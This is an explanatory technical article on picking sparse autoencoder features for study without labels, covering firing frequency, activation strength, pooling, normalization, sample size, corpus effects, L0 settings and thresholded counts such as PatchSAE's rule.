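# Choosing sparse autoencoder features to study without labels: firing frequency, activation strength and thresholded counts

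## Sparse autoencoder features and what makes one worth studying

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, such as a language model or an image encoder. It rewrites each activation vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, as a sum of a few items from a much longer list of learned directions. Each direction is called a feature, and the whole list is called the dictionary. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network from its internal workings as well as its outputs.

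Researchers study sparse autoencoder features rather than single neurons because one neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. This is still a hypothesis for large language models, but features are often easier to interpret than neurons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) generated explanations for features, including one that fires on feminine pronouns and nouns and another that fires on adjectives of expertise such as "skilled" and "qualified".

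Many other features fire on fragments of words, on punctuation or on no pattern a reader can name, and some never fire at all. The trained autoencoder doesn't label these different kinds of features, so researchers usually choose which to study using easily computed statistics: how often a feature fires, how strongly it fires, and on how many inputs its activation passes some threshold. Whether these statistics find the right features depends on how the autoencoder produces them and on what makes a feature worth studying.

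### From activations to features and back

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries, and let the dictionary have $F$ features, with $F$ usually much larger than $d$. The encoder and the decoder are

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the $F$ results to zero and leaves none negative. The number $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and the feature fires on a token (or, in vision, on an image patch) when $z_i$ is above zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder direction $d_i$, so the reconstruction is simply

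$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i,$$

and features that do not fire add nothing. For a sense of the sizes, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with a small language model, Pythia-70m, in which every token yields a vector of 512 numbers. Their dictionary had 8,192 features, and in the sparsest setting 64 of them were active on each token.

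Training minimizes a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. With more features than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to reconstruct $x$ exactly, and the penalty pushes training towards those that use few features at a time. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active per input.

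Counting active features gives no useful gradient to train on, so early language-model autoencoders instead penalized the sum of the activations, known as the L1 norm. This penalty depends on how strongly features activate as well as how many do, so it shrinks every activation towards zero. Researchers typically fix the length of each decoder direction at one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making all activations smaller and all decoder directions longer, without switching off any features.

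Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and zeroes the rest, which fixes L0 at $k$. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced BatchTopK in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). It keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so L0 averages $k$ but can vary between inputs. In one of their autoencoders, some tokens activated a single feature and others more than 80. After training, one global threshold replaces selection within the batch.

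*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU for sparse autoencoders. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. The loss penalizes L0 directly, with a gradient estimated from values close to the threshold.

How to interpret a firing count depends on the autoencoder variant. Under TopK, a feature can fail to fire on a token just because $k$ others were stronger there. Under JumpReLU, other features' activations don't affect whether a feature fires, but the smallest nonzero activation varies by feature.

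A low loss doesn't mean that the features are worth studying. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k=1$, which could assign every possible activation vector its own feature. Its reconstruction would be perfect, but its features would explain nothing about the activations.

### More features than anyone can read

A dictionary of 16,384 features is now an ordinary size for research. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of this size on a single layer of GPT-2. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features for Google's Gemma 3 language models, with L0 targets between 10 and 150. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, trained on GPT-4, has 16 million features.

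People read far fewer features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) judged 56 by hand in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, and Paulo, Mallen and their co-authors collected human ratings for 81 explanations. Carefully inspecting a hundred features is realistic, but that is 0.6% of a dictionary of 16,384 and 0.01% of a dictionary of a million. At five minutes per feature, reading all million would take about 40 working years.

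*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations for sparse autoencoders, starts from the fact that nobody has ground-truth labels for a language model's internal features. Models trained on board games do have known features, supplied by the state of the board, but the measures built on them do not carry over to language. There may also be no single correct set of features to label. Several different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, and Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat any one of them as a valid approximate decomposition, not as the list of true features. A selection rule can therefore be right or wrong only relative to a stated idea of what makes a feature worth having.

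### Five meanings of "interesting"

The least demanding criterion, and the easiest to check, is that the feature fires on real data often enough to be part of how the autoencoder represents its inputs.

More often people mean that the feature's examples share a pattern, so that someone who reads them could guess whether the feature will fire on a new passage. "Interpretable" usually means this, but it is a weaker reason to study a feature than it sounds. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still obtained plausible automatic explanations. A feature can pick up a regularity in the text without revealing anything the network learned.

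A third test is stability, or whether the feature reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed. The new dictionary will differ from the first, sometimes greatly. Lim and colleagues cite a comparison on the language model Llama 3 8B in which two runs shared only about 30% of their features. A feature that appears under only one seed may depend more on the autoencoder's random starting point than on the language model.

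A feature is also more worth studying if it captures more than a single word. One that fires on every "therefore" is in use, has an obvious pattern and may well be stable, but a researcher could learn almost as much from a text search. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked features of the model Gemma-3-4B-Instruct by how much more often they fired on reasoning text than on other text. Of the top 100, 96 responded to particular tokens, and closer analysis of the other four found no genuine reasoning features. A researcher who relied on the ranking alone would have wrongly reported all 100 as reasoning features. The result covers only one layer and one dataset, and this kind of ranking favors features that detect single words, because reasoning text has its own vocabulary.

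Last, a feature may matter because it affects the model's output. Showing this requires intervening on the feature. Barez and colleagues list three checks: whether removing the feature removes the behavior, whether activating it alone produces the behavior, and whether the effect matches the concept and nothing else.

The second and fifth meanings can conflict. In the language model Gemma 2 9B, Paulo, Mallen and their co-authors found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the passages on which it fires have no simple description. Across the features they tested, those whose firing was easier to predict from an explanation had effects on the output that were slightly harder to explain. Selecting only features with readable examples will therefore discard some influential ones.

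So a statistic can track one of these meanings and be nearly useless for another. Firing frequency shows whether a feature is in use, more or less by definition, but it is a poor guide to stability. Lim and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With stable features as the positive cases, firing frequency alone scored 0.610 on Pythia-70m and 0.494 on GPT-2 small, where it was no better than chance.

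Other quality measures have the same problem, including in image models. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared standard measures for autoencoders trained on image models, including reconstruction, sparsity and the geometry of the dictionary. The measures correlated neither with one another nor with a score based on explanations. Karvonen and colleagues found that, for whole dictionaries of language features, better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve results on practical tasks. Their suite is now the field's standard benchmark, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). That paper's subtitle describes a similar gap: "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

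### What counts as label-free

A selection method is label-free if nobody has to annotate the inputs, whether with classes, such as the species of bird in a photograph, or with concepts, such as whether a review is positive. Sparse probing, one of the SAEBench evaluations, is a typical method that requires labels. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks on topics such as profession, sentiment and language, and looks for the features whose mean activation differs most between positive and negative examples. The ranking of reasoning features above also requires labels, because someone has to identify which texts contain reasoning. Such methods work well for a concept the researcher already has in mind, but they cannot find a feature for a concept nobody thought to label. Gao and colleagues, who built a similar test from 61 datasets, acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are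 natural.

A label-free method can use activations and the autoencoder's weights. It can also use token identities, because the model's own tokenizer supplies them. Using a language model as a judge counts as label-free here too, because no person labels the data. This is debatable, since the judge brings a great deal of human knowledge from its training.

Paulo, Mallen and their co-authors estimated in 2024 that the simplest kind of scoring, with 100 text examples per feature, would cost about $590 per 100,000 features with the open model Llama 70B as the judge and about $5,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scoring a dictionary of a million features would therefore cost about $5,900 or $55,000. The most expensive method they priced, in which the judge predicts the activation on one token at a time, would cost $219,000 per 100,000 features with Claude. A single pass over the data gives firing statistics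 for every feature, so it makes sense to filter on those first and use the judge only on the features that remain.

### Scoring whether examples share a pattern

Much of the evidence on selection rules rests on two measurements, and both concern the second meaning of "interesting".

The automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict where a feature fires from a short explanation of the feature. A language model first writes the explanation after reading passages on which the feature fires. A language model acting as judge then receives the explanation and new passages, without the activations, and predicts where the feature fires. In the SAEBench version, the judge sees 14 passages per feature, ten random and four that activate it, and the score is the fraction it gets right. If none of the random passages happens to activate the feature, a judge that always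 answered "no" would get 10 out of 14 right, or 0.71, so a score of 0.75 is very little evidence that the explanation is good.

Other versions use other scales. In simulation, the oldest version, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Chiaburu and colleagues applied this to images by having a model caption each patch. In detection, the judge predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature, and in fuzzing, whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports both as an AUROC and claims in its subtitle that pipeline choices dominate the variance in such scores. Scores from two papers are comparable only if they were computed in the same way.

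Paulo, Mallen and their co-authors found that these scores agree moderately with human ratings, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. An explanation can be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" earned a high score.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the feature may be unreadable or the explanation may be bad. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test does not use an explanation. The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens and has to pick the intruder, the one that does not activate the feature. The other four activate it at a similar strength, while the intruder activates some other feature. Highlights mark the tokens on which the feature fires, and the intruder has highlights on random tokens so that the judge can't identify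 it by their absence. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over ten levels of activation strength, and guessing yields 20%.

Both people and language models can take the test, and on the 56 features that both judged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The test does not screen out trivial features. A feature that fires only on the word "the" should pass almost every time, since four of the five passages will have "the" highlighted and the fifth will usually have something else highlighted.

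## Measuring how often and how strongly each feature fires

Firing statistics come from a single pass over text or images that the autoencoder did not see in training. A researcher runs this held-out corpus through the model, takes the activation vectors at the autoencoder's layer and encodes them. Instead of storing the result for every token, the researcher can keep a running record for each feature of the number of firings, the sum of the activations, the largest activation, and a short list of the strongest examples and their locations. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses a separate sample of a million activations just to measure frequencies, so that features are not classified as rare or common on the same texts later used to test them.

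Write $z_{n,i}$ for the activation of feature $i$ on token $n$, and $c_i$ for the number of the $N$ tokens on which it is above zero. Then

$$p_i = \frac{c_i}{N}, \qquad \mu_i = \frac{1}{c_i}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_{n,i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_{n,i} = p_i\,\mu_i .$$

Each feature has a firing frequency, an activation strength and an overall mean activation. Firing frequency and activation strength vary over several orders of magnitude within one dictionary, so Lim and colleagues take the base-10 logarithm of each.

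Because the overall mean is the product of firing frequency and strength, very different features can have the same mean. A feature that fires on 2% of tokens with a strength of 0.5 has an overall mean of 0.01, and so does one that fires on 0.01% of tokens with a strength of 100. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) makes the same point about averages within a sentence, where steady moderate activity and one large spike can produce similar values. It is safer to record frequency and strength separately and multiply them only when the product is needed.

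Two further statistics describe the top of the range: the maximum, and the mean of the $r$ largest activations,

$$M_i = \max_n z_{n,i}, \qquad T_i(r) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} z_{(j),i},$$

where $z_{(1),i}$ is the largest activation, $z_{(2),i}$ the next largest, and so on. Both depend on the size of the corpus, since adding text can raise them but never lower them. The second also covers a different part of the range for each feature. With $r = 10$, it averages the top tenth of the firings of a feature that fired 100 times, but only the top ten-thousandth for one that fired 100,000 times.

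Two papers report a frequency and a mean for each feature but use conflicting names for these quantities. *SAUCE* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to make vision-language models forget chosen concepts. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studies how a chat model represents its default assistant character and the personas it plays.

| Work | Name for firing frequency | What the mean averages over |
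|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | activation frequency | firings only |
| Lim and colleagues | activation frequency | firings only |
| Li and colleagues | feature sparsity | firings only when describing features; all images when ranking them for a concept |
| Danilov and colleagues | density | all samples |

### What "sparsity" refers to

The term "sparsity" causes the most confusion. Li and colleagues use it to mean firing frequency, so a feature that fires often has high sparsity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) also assigns a sparsity to each feature, but there a sparse feature is one that rarely occurs. Li and colleagues switch between the two meanings. They say that the number of features falls as sparsity increases, meaning frequency, and then conclude that most features have high sparsity, meaning that most fire rarely.

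"Sparsity" can also describe a whole code. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) plots the average number of active features (L0) and describes the result as a tradeoff between sparsity and unexplained variance. An older paper, *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016), has separate names for the two ideas. "Population sparsity" means that few features describe each sample, and "lifetime sparsity" means that each feature describes few samples.

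Neuroscientists often measure lifetime sparsity with a formula that also takes strength into account. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* uses $S = 1 - E[r]^2/E[r^2]$, where $r$ is the response of one unit. For a sparse autoencoder feature whose activations have standard deviation $s_i$ across its firings, this works out to

$$S_i = 1 - \frac{p_i}{1 + s_i^2/\mu_i^2}.$$

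If a feature always fires at the same strength, $S_i$ is $1 - p_i$. Otherwise, a feature can score as sparser than another that fires just as often, because its activations vary more.

With plain firing counts, the per-feature and per-input views are tied together exactly. Adding up the frequencies of all $F$ features and swapping the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{F} p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\mathbf{1}[z_{n,i}>0] = \text{L0}.$$

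The main dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues have 16,384 features, 64 of which are active on each token, so the mean firing frequency is 64/16,384, or 0.39%. A dictionary of a million features with an L0 of 100 has a mean of 0.01%. A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens is rarer than average in the first dictionary and ten times as common as average in the second. A fixed frequency cut-off therefore does not carry over between dictionaries of different sizes.

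The identity also helps catch mistakes. If the computed frequencies add up to 300 for an autoencoder whose published L0 is 64, the most likely explanation is an error such as using the wrong layer or skipping a normalization step.

### Tokens, patches, images and documents

A frequency means little without its unit. Suppose a feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next. The chance that it fires at least once in a document of $T$ tokens is

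$$1-(1-p)^T.$$

For the average feature above, with $p$ at 0.39%, this comes to 39% for a passage of 128 tokens and 98% for one of 1,024. A feature that fires on few tokens can therefore fire in nearly every long document. Real firings tend to cluster, which lowers the per-document figures, but they remain much higher than the per-token rate.

In vision, firing frequency can be counted over patches or whole images. Li and colleagues count images, but they encode only one vector per image, at the last image token. Their frequency is therefore the share of images in which the feature fires at that token, which could be far lower than the share in which it fires on at least one patch.

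Danilov and colleagues needed both kinds of count in one study. They counted over 42,500 samples, each a prompt with the model's reply. For token positions that occur once per sample, such as the marker that opens the model's turn, they kept a feature only if it fired in at least 40% of samples. The words "you" and "I" can occur several times, so for these they counted a feature as active in a sample if it fired on any occurrence, and recorded its strongest activation. More occurrences mean more chances to fire, so they raised the cut-off to 60%.

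Taking the strongest activation in this way is called max pooling. One can also pool by taking the mean over the document's tokens, or by counting the tokens on which the feature fires. Activations are never negative, so all three agree on whether a feature fired in a document at all. They disagree about how much. Take two documents of 100 tokens. In one the feature fires once, with an activation of 10, and in the other it fires on 50 tokens, each time with an activation of 0.5:

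| | Maximum | Mean | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong firing | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fifty weak firings | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50 |

The first document ranks highest by maximum, while the second ranks highest by mean and by count. The pooled frequencies can also differ when firing is defined by a threshold above zero.

No single pooling method did best in every experiment. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling methods for detecting environmental, social and governance topics from a model's ordinary activations. Max pooling did best on the social and governance tasks, and using only the last token did best on the environmental one. For document search with sparse autoencoder features, *Latent Terms* (2026) found max pooling consistently a little worse than summing, probably because the maximum discards repeated weak activations. Neither experiment tested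 which features are worth studying. For choosing those, the maximum suits features that mark a single word or event, and the thresholded count suits features that track a topic through a text.

Feature frequencies also depend on whether pooling comes before or after the encoder. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) averages the model's activations over each chunk of text and then encodes the average, so each chunk gets one sparse code and L0 is the number of active features per chunk. These frequencies are not comparable with those found by encoding each token and then pooling.

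### Putting activations on one scale

Activation strengths are comparable between features only if all decoder directions have the same length. A feature adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction. Doubling $z_i$ and halving $d_i$ leaves that product unchanged, so the raw activation on its own has no fixed scale. The remedy is to move the length into the activation:

$$z_i\,d_i = \big(z_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert\big)\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}.$$

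The number to compare is $z_i\lVert d_i\rVert$, the size of what the feature adds. A feature with an activation of 2 and a decoder direction of length 3 contributes 6, while one with an activation of 5 and a direction of length 0.5 contributes 2.5.

Many autoencoders need no correction, because training holds every decoder direction at length one. Lim and colleagues did this so that they could compare magnitudes across features and runs. Others let the lengths vary. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic's interpretability team described one such method, which includes the lengths in the sparsity penalty. After training, the team multiplies each feature's encoder weights and bias by the length of its decoder direction and divides the direction by the same number, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

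Rescaling a feature in a JumpReLU autoencoder also requires multiplying its threshold by the same factor. In a TopK autoencoder, rescaling the encoder could change which features make the top $k$, so it is safer to select the features first and then rescale their activations. Done correctly, rescaling changes a feature's activation strengths, maximum and overall mean but not its firing frequency, because multiplying by a positive number leaves zeros at zero and positive activations positive.

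Activation strengths are also hard to compare between autoencoders because their inputs may be scaled differently. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes multiplying all activation vectors by one constant so that their average length is the square root of their dimension. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, scales the training inputs to a mean squared length of one. Vectors of 2,304 numbers, the size in Gemma-2-2B, would have an average length of 48 under the first convention and about 1 under the second. The same feature's activations could therefore be nearly 50 times larger under the first.

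### How many tokens are enough

A feature with true frequency $p$ will fire about $Np$ times in $N$ tokens. If tokens were independent, the standard error of the measured frequency would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

which for a rare feature is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$ of the frequency itself. Ten firings give a relative error of roughly 32%, a hundred give 10% and a thousand give 3%. The number of firings matters here, and the size of the corpus only through it. The same holds for activation strength, whose standard error is $s_i/\sqrt{c_i}$. Lim and colleagues left out features with fewer than 100 firings in their 1.31 million held-out tokens because statistics computed over the firings alone are unreliable below that.

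The corpus size needed depends on the dictionary. On average, a feature fires $N \times \text{L0}/F$ times, where $N$ is the number of tokens, L0 is the average number of features active per token, and $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured firing rates on 128,000 tokens for dictionaries of 4,096 features with 64 active per token, an average of 2,000 firings per feature. In a dictionary of a million features with an L0 of 100, the same tokens would give about 13 firings per feature.

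Most features fire less often than the average, because a few frequent ones raise it. In the vision autoencoder of Li and colleagues, most frequencies lie between one in a million and one in ten thousand. These were computed on ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, so most features fired on between one and about 130 images. At the bottom of that range, the measured frequency is a very unreliable estimate of the true one.

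Some rare features are still good ones. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised half of the diaphragm that fired on 159 of 500,000 samples, or 0.03%. It was among the easiest features to predict from a written explanation. With 159 firings, the margin of error is a tolerable 16% or so either way. In a sample of 10,000, the feature would have fired about three times on average, with a 4% chance of not firing at all.

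When a feature does not fire at all, the data still put an upper limit on its frequency. The probability of no firings in $N$ independent tokens is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

With 95% confidence, a feature that never fires in 100,000 tokens has a frequency below 0.003%. This is a weak limit for a large dictionary, where a frequency of 0.003% could be ordinary. Anthropic counted a feature as dead only after it failed to fire in 10 million samples, which lowers the limit to 0.00003%.

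These error estimates are all too small, because real tokens are not independent. A feature for chess notation might fire 200 times in one annotated game and nowhere else in the corpus. The formula would give a relative error of 7%, even though the corpus in effect contains only one observation. Survey statisticians correct for this clustering by multiplying the variance by the design effect, $1+(T-1)\rho$, where $T$ is the number of tokens per document and $\rho$ is the correlation between firings on two tokens of the same document. With 1,024 tokens per document and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 11. A million tokens then give an estimate about as precise as 90,000 independent tokens would, and the true standard error is more than three times the one from the formula.

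The simplest safeguard is to count documents as well as tokens. If none of $D$ documents activates the feature, the limit of $3/D$ applies to the share of documents that activate it, without any assumption about the tokens within them. Another safeguard is to split the corpus in half and compare the two sets of frequencies. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* includes this check. The split should keep each document whole, because a document with tokens in both halves makes the two sets of frequencies agree more than they should.

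### The corpus and its special tokens

A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct for an unrepresentative corpus. A feature that fires on 60% of Korean passages and on nothing else has a frequency of 0.6% in a corpus that is 1% Korean and 30% in one that is half Korean. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know the corpus to interpret a frequency. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026), which aims to remove language identity from text embeddings, computes a separate frequency for every feature in each language.

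Even a single paper can mix corpora. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) applies the same cut-off, a frequency above 10%, to two groups of autoencoders. Its researchers trained one group themselves and measured its feature frequencies on 100 million tokens of the web corpus C4. They took the frequencies for the other group, the Gemma Scope autoencoders, from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature statistics. The choice of text hardly matters for a feature that fires on half of all tokens, but it could put a feature near 10% on either side of the cut-off.

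The total number of firings also depends on the corpus. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran released Gemma Scope autoencoders on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. One autoencoder with a nominal L0 of 107 averaged 118.4 active features, so its mean firing frequency was 11% higher than the nominal value implies. Another, with a nominal L0 of 38, averaged 38.0.

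Special tokens can distort the figures. Language models usually process a marker at the start of each text, and sometimes an end marker and padding that fills short texts up to a fixed length. The model's activation at the start marker is often many times larger than at any ordinary token. Gemma Scope's training data left out all three kinds of token, so its autoencoders never learned to represent them, and the features that fire on them are close to arbitrary.

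Including the start marker could seriously distort a ranking. It makes up 0.78% of positions in passages of 128 tokens, so a feature that fires on nothing else would have a frequency of 0.78%, twice the average in the GPT-2 dictionaries above, and probably a very large maximum activation. It would look like a strong and fairly common feature. Researchers usually exclude these positions. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) excludes the start marker and padding.

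Qwen Scope, a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, filters out activations with a large norm. Its makers did not specify the threshold, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. Anyone computing firing frequencies for these autoencoders also has to guess the threshold.

### The L0 of the autoencoder

Frequencies also depend on how the autoencoder was set up, above all on its L0, the average number of features that fire per input, because the frequencies of all the features add up to L0. L0 can itself shift considerably with training choices. Anthropic's 2024 update reports cases where training for twice as long with half as many features changed the reconstruction error and the sum of activations by less than 1%, while L0 fell by 30%. Nearly the same total activation was spread over 30% fewer firings, so the average firing became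 about 40% stronger. The mean frequency also rose by about 40%, because the firings were divided among half as many features.

The choice of L0 can also change what the features represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that an L0 below the number of concepts active in the model makes features mix concepts that tend to occur together. They first showed this with artificial data, where they knew the true concepts. Each of five concepts was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2, and the first concept tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They started another at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The features for the other four concepts each absorbed part of the first concept's direction. In a version where the first concept tended to be absent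 when the others were present, those features absorbed a negative part of its direction.

The reconstruction loss causes this mixing. If the autoencoder can use too few features, some active concept goes unrepresented, and a feature that already includes a little of a concept that often occurs with its own will reduce the resulting error on average. In a larger simulation with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an autoencoder with an L0 of 5. Its mixed features had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct features under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also damaged some features, but many stayed correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every feature.

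The true features of a real language model are unknown, so the two researchers looked for a measurable sign that learned features mix concepts. Features that mix the same concepts have decoder directions that point partly the same way, which raises the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of directions. In the simulations, this average was lowest at the true L0. They then trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked at about the same L0. Many public autoencoders have an L0 under 100.

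The simulations are strong evidence that the mechanism exists. The figure of 200 is much less certain, since it comes from a few layers of two small models. For one Gemma layer, the similarity curve is nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure for ruling out values that are clearly too low, not for finding the best one. There may be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some features in Gemma-2-2b seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

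Firing statistics don't reveal whether a feature blends two concepts, because such a feature has an ordinary frequency and strength, both of which describe the blend. Raising L0 to reduce blending can make more features depend on the random seed. In the TopK dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, the share of features that almost never reappeared under another random seed rose from 5.3% at an L0 of 32 to 11.8% at 80.

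## Setting the activation threshold for counting

A raw firing count adds one for every activation above zero, whether it is 0.02 or 20. Weak firings usually outnumber strong ones, so they can make up most of the count even when they have little relation to the pattern in the feature's strongest examples.

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) measured how the activation threshold affects what a feature appears to detect in a model that predicts protein structure. The model's inputs are residues, the amino acids that make up a protein chain, so it is easy to check what a feature fires on. One feature looks like a detector for the amino acid glutamine. Among activations of at least 60% of the feature's maximum, 65% fall on glutamine, but only 8% do when the threshold is lowered to 15% of the maximum. For a leucine feature, the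 same change lowers the share on leucine only from 100% to 67%. So weak firings are mostly unrelated to the apparent meaning of some features, but for others they mostly still match it.

Superposition may explain some of the unrelated firings. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading for concept $j$ as

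$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i),$$

where $h$ is the model's activation vector, $a_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. Suppose concept $j$ is absent, but three other concepts are present at strength 5, each with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to $v_j$. The reading for $j$ is then 1.5 instead of zero. Stevinson and colleagues use this interference to explain how small changes to an image can fool a classifier, and they do not discuss weak autoencoder firings. But an autoencoder's encoder also takes dot products with the activation vector, so similar leakage could cause weak firings wherever the bias and activation function fail to remove it.

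A thresholded count leaves the weak firings out. For a threshold $\tau$,

$$K_i(\tau) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[z_{n,i} > \tau] = c_i\,G_i(\tau),$$

where $c_i$ is the feature's number of firings and $G_i(\tau)$ is the share of those firings above $\tau$. Without the factor $G_i$, this is just the frequency ranking. A threshold can therefore only change the ranking if $G_i$ differs between features, and whether it does depends heavily on how the researcher sets $\tau$.

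### PatchSAE's counting rule

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, introduced an early count of this kind for images. Their autoencoder, PatchSAE, has 49,152 features and reads the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The encoder divides each image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches. The counting rule has three steps:

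1. For each patch $j$ of image $i$, compare the activation of feature $s$ with a small positive number $\tau$, and record a 1 if it is higher and a 0 if not.
2. Add up the ones over the patches of the image. The result, $a_i[s]$, is the number of patches on which the feature is active.
3. Add up $a_i[s]$ over all images of a class, or over the whole dataset.

If a feature for dogs' noses activates above the threshold on three patches of one image, two of another and none of a third, its count for the three images is five.

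Turning activations into ones and zeros prevents a single very strong patch from dominating an image's total, but it makes the count depend on how much of each image the feature covers. A feature for sky can cover half of every outdoor photograph, while one for noses covers a patch or two. A total of 10,000 patches could come from 10,000 images with one patch each or from about 51 images that the feature covers completely. It helps to count images at the same threshold too, since dividing the patch count by the image count gives the average number of patches covered in images where the feature fires. Lim, Choi and colleagues report the share of images on which a feature fires, but they include any activation above zero, so this share is not directly comparable with their thresholded patch count.

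They also tested whether the features with high counts matter for classification. CLIP classified 68.25% of ImageNet images correctly from its original activations, 64.82% from PatchSAE's reconstruction of them and 0.1% with every feature switched off. Accuracy fell sharply when they switched off the features with the highest counts for each class, but switching off those with the highest counts over the whole dataset, or features chosen at random, had little effect until many were switched off.

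This is discouraging for label-free selection, which can use dataset counts but not class counts, because class counts require labels. A feature that is active in images of every kind will have a high dataset count but will not help to tell a hen from a car. It may still be worth studying for other reasons, but a high dataset count is not evidence of that.

### Thresholds inside the autoencoder

A counting threshold changes only the number of firings counted, whereas the thresholds inside an autoencoder determine which features contribute to the reconstruction and how weak a recorded firing can be.

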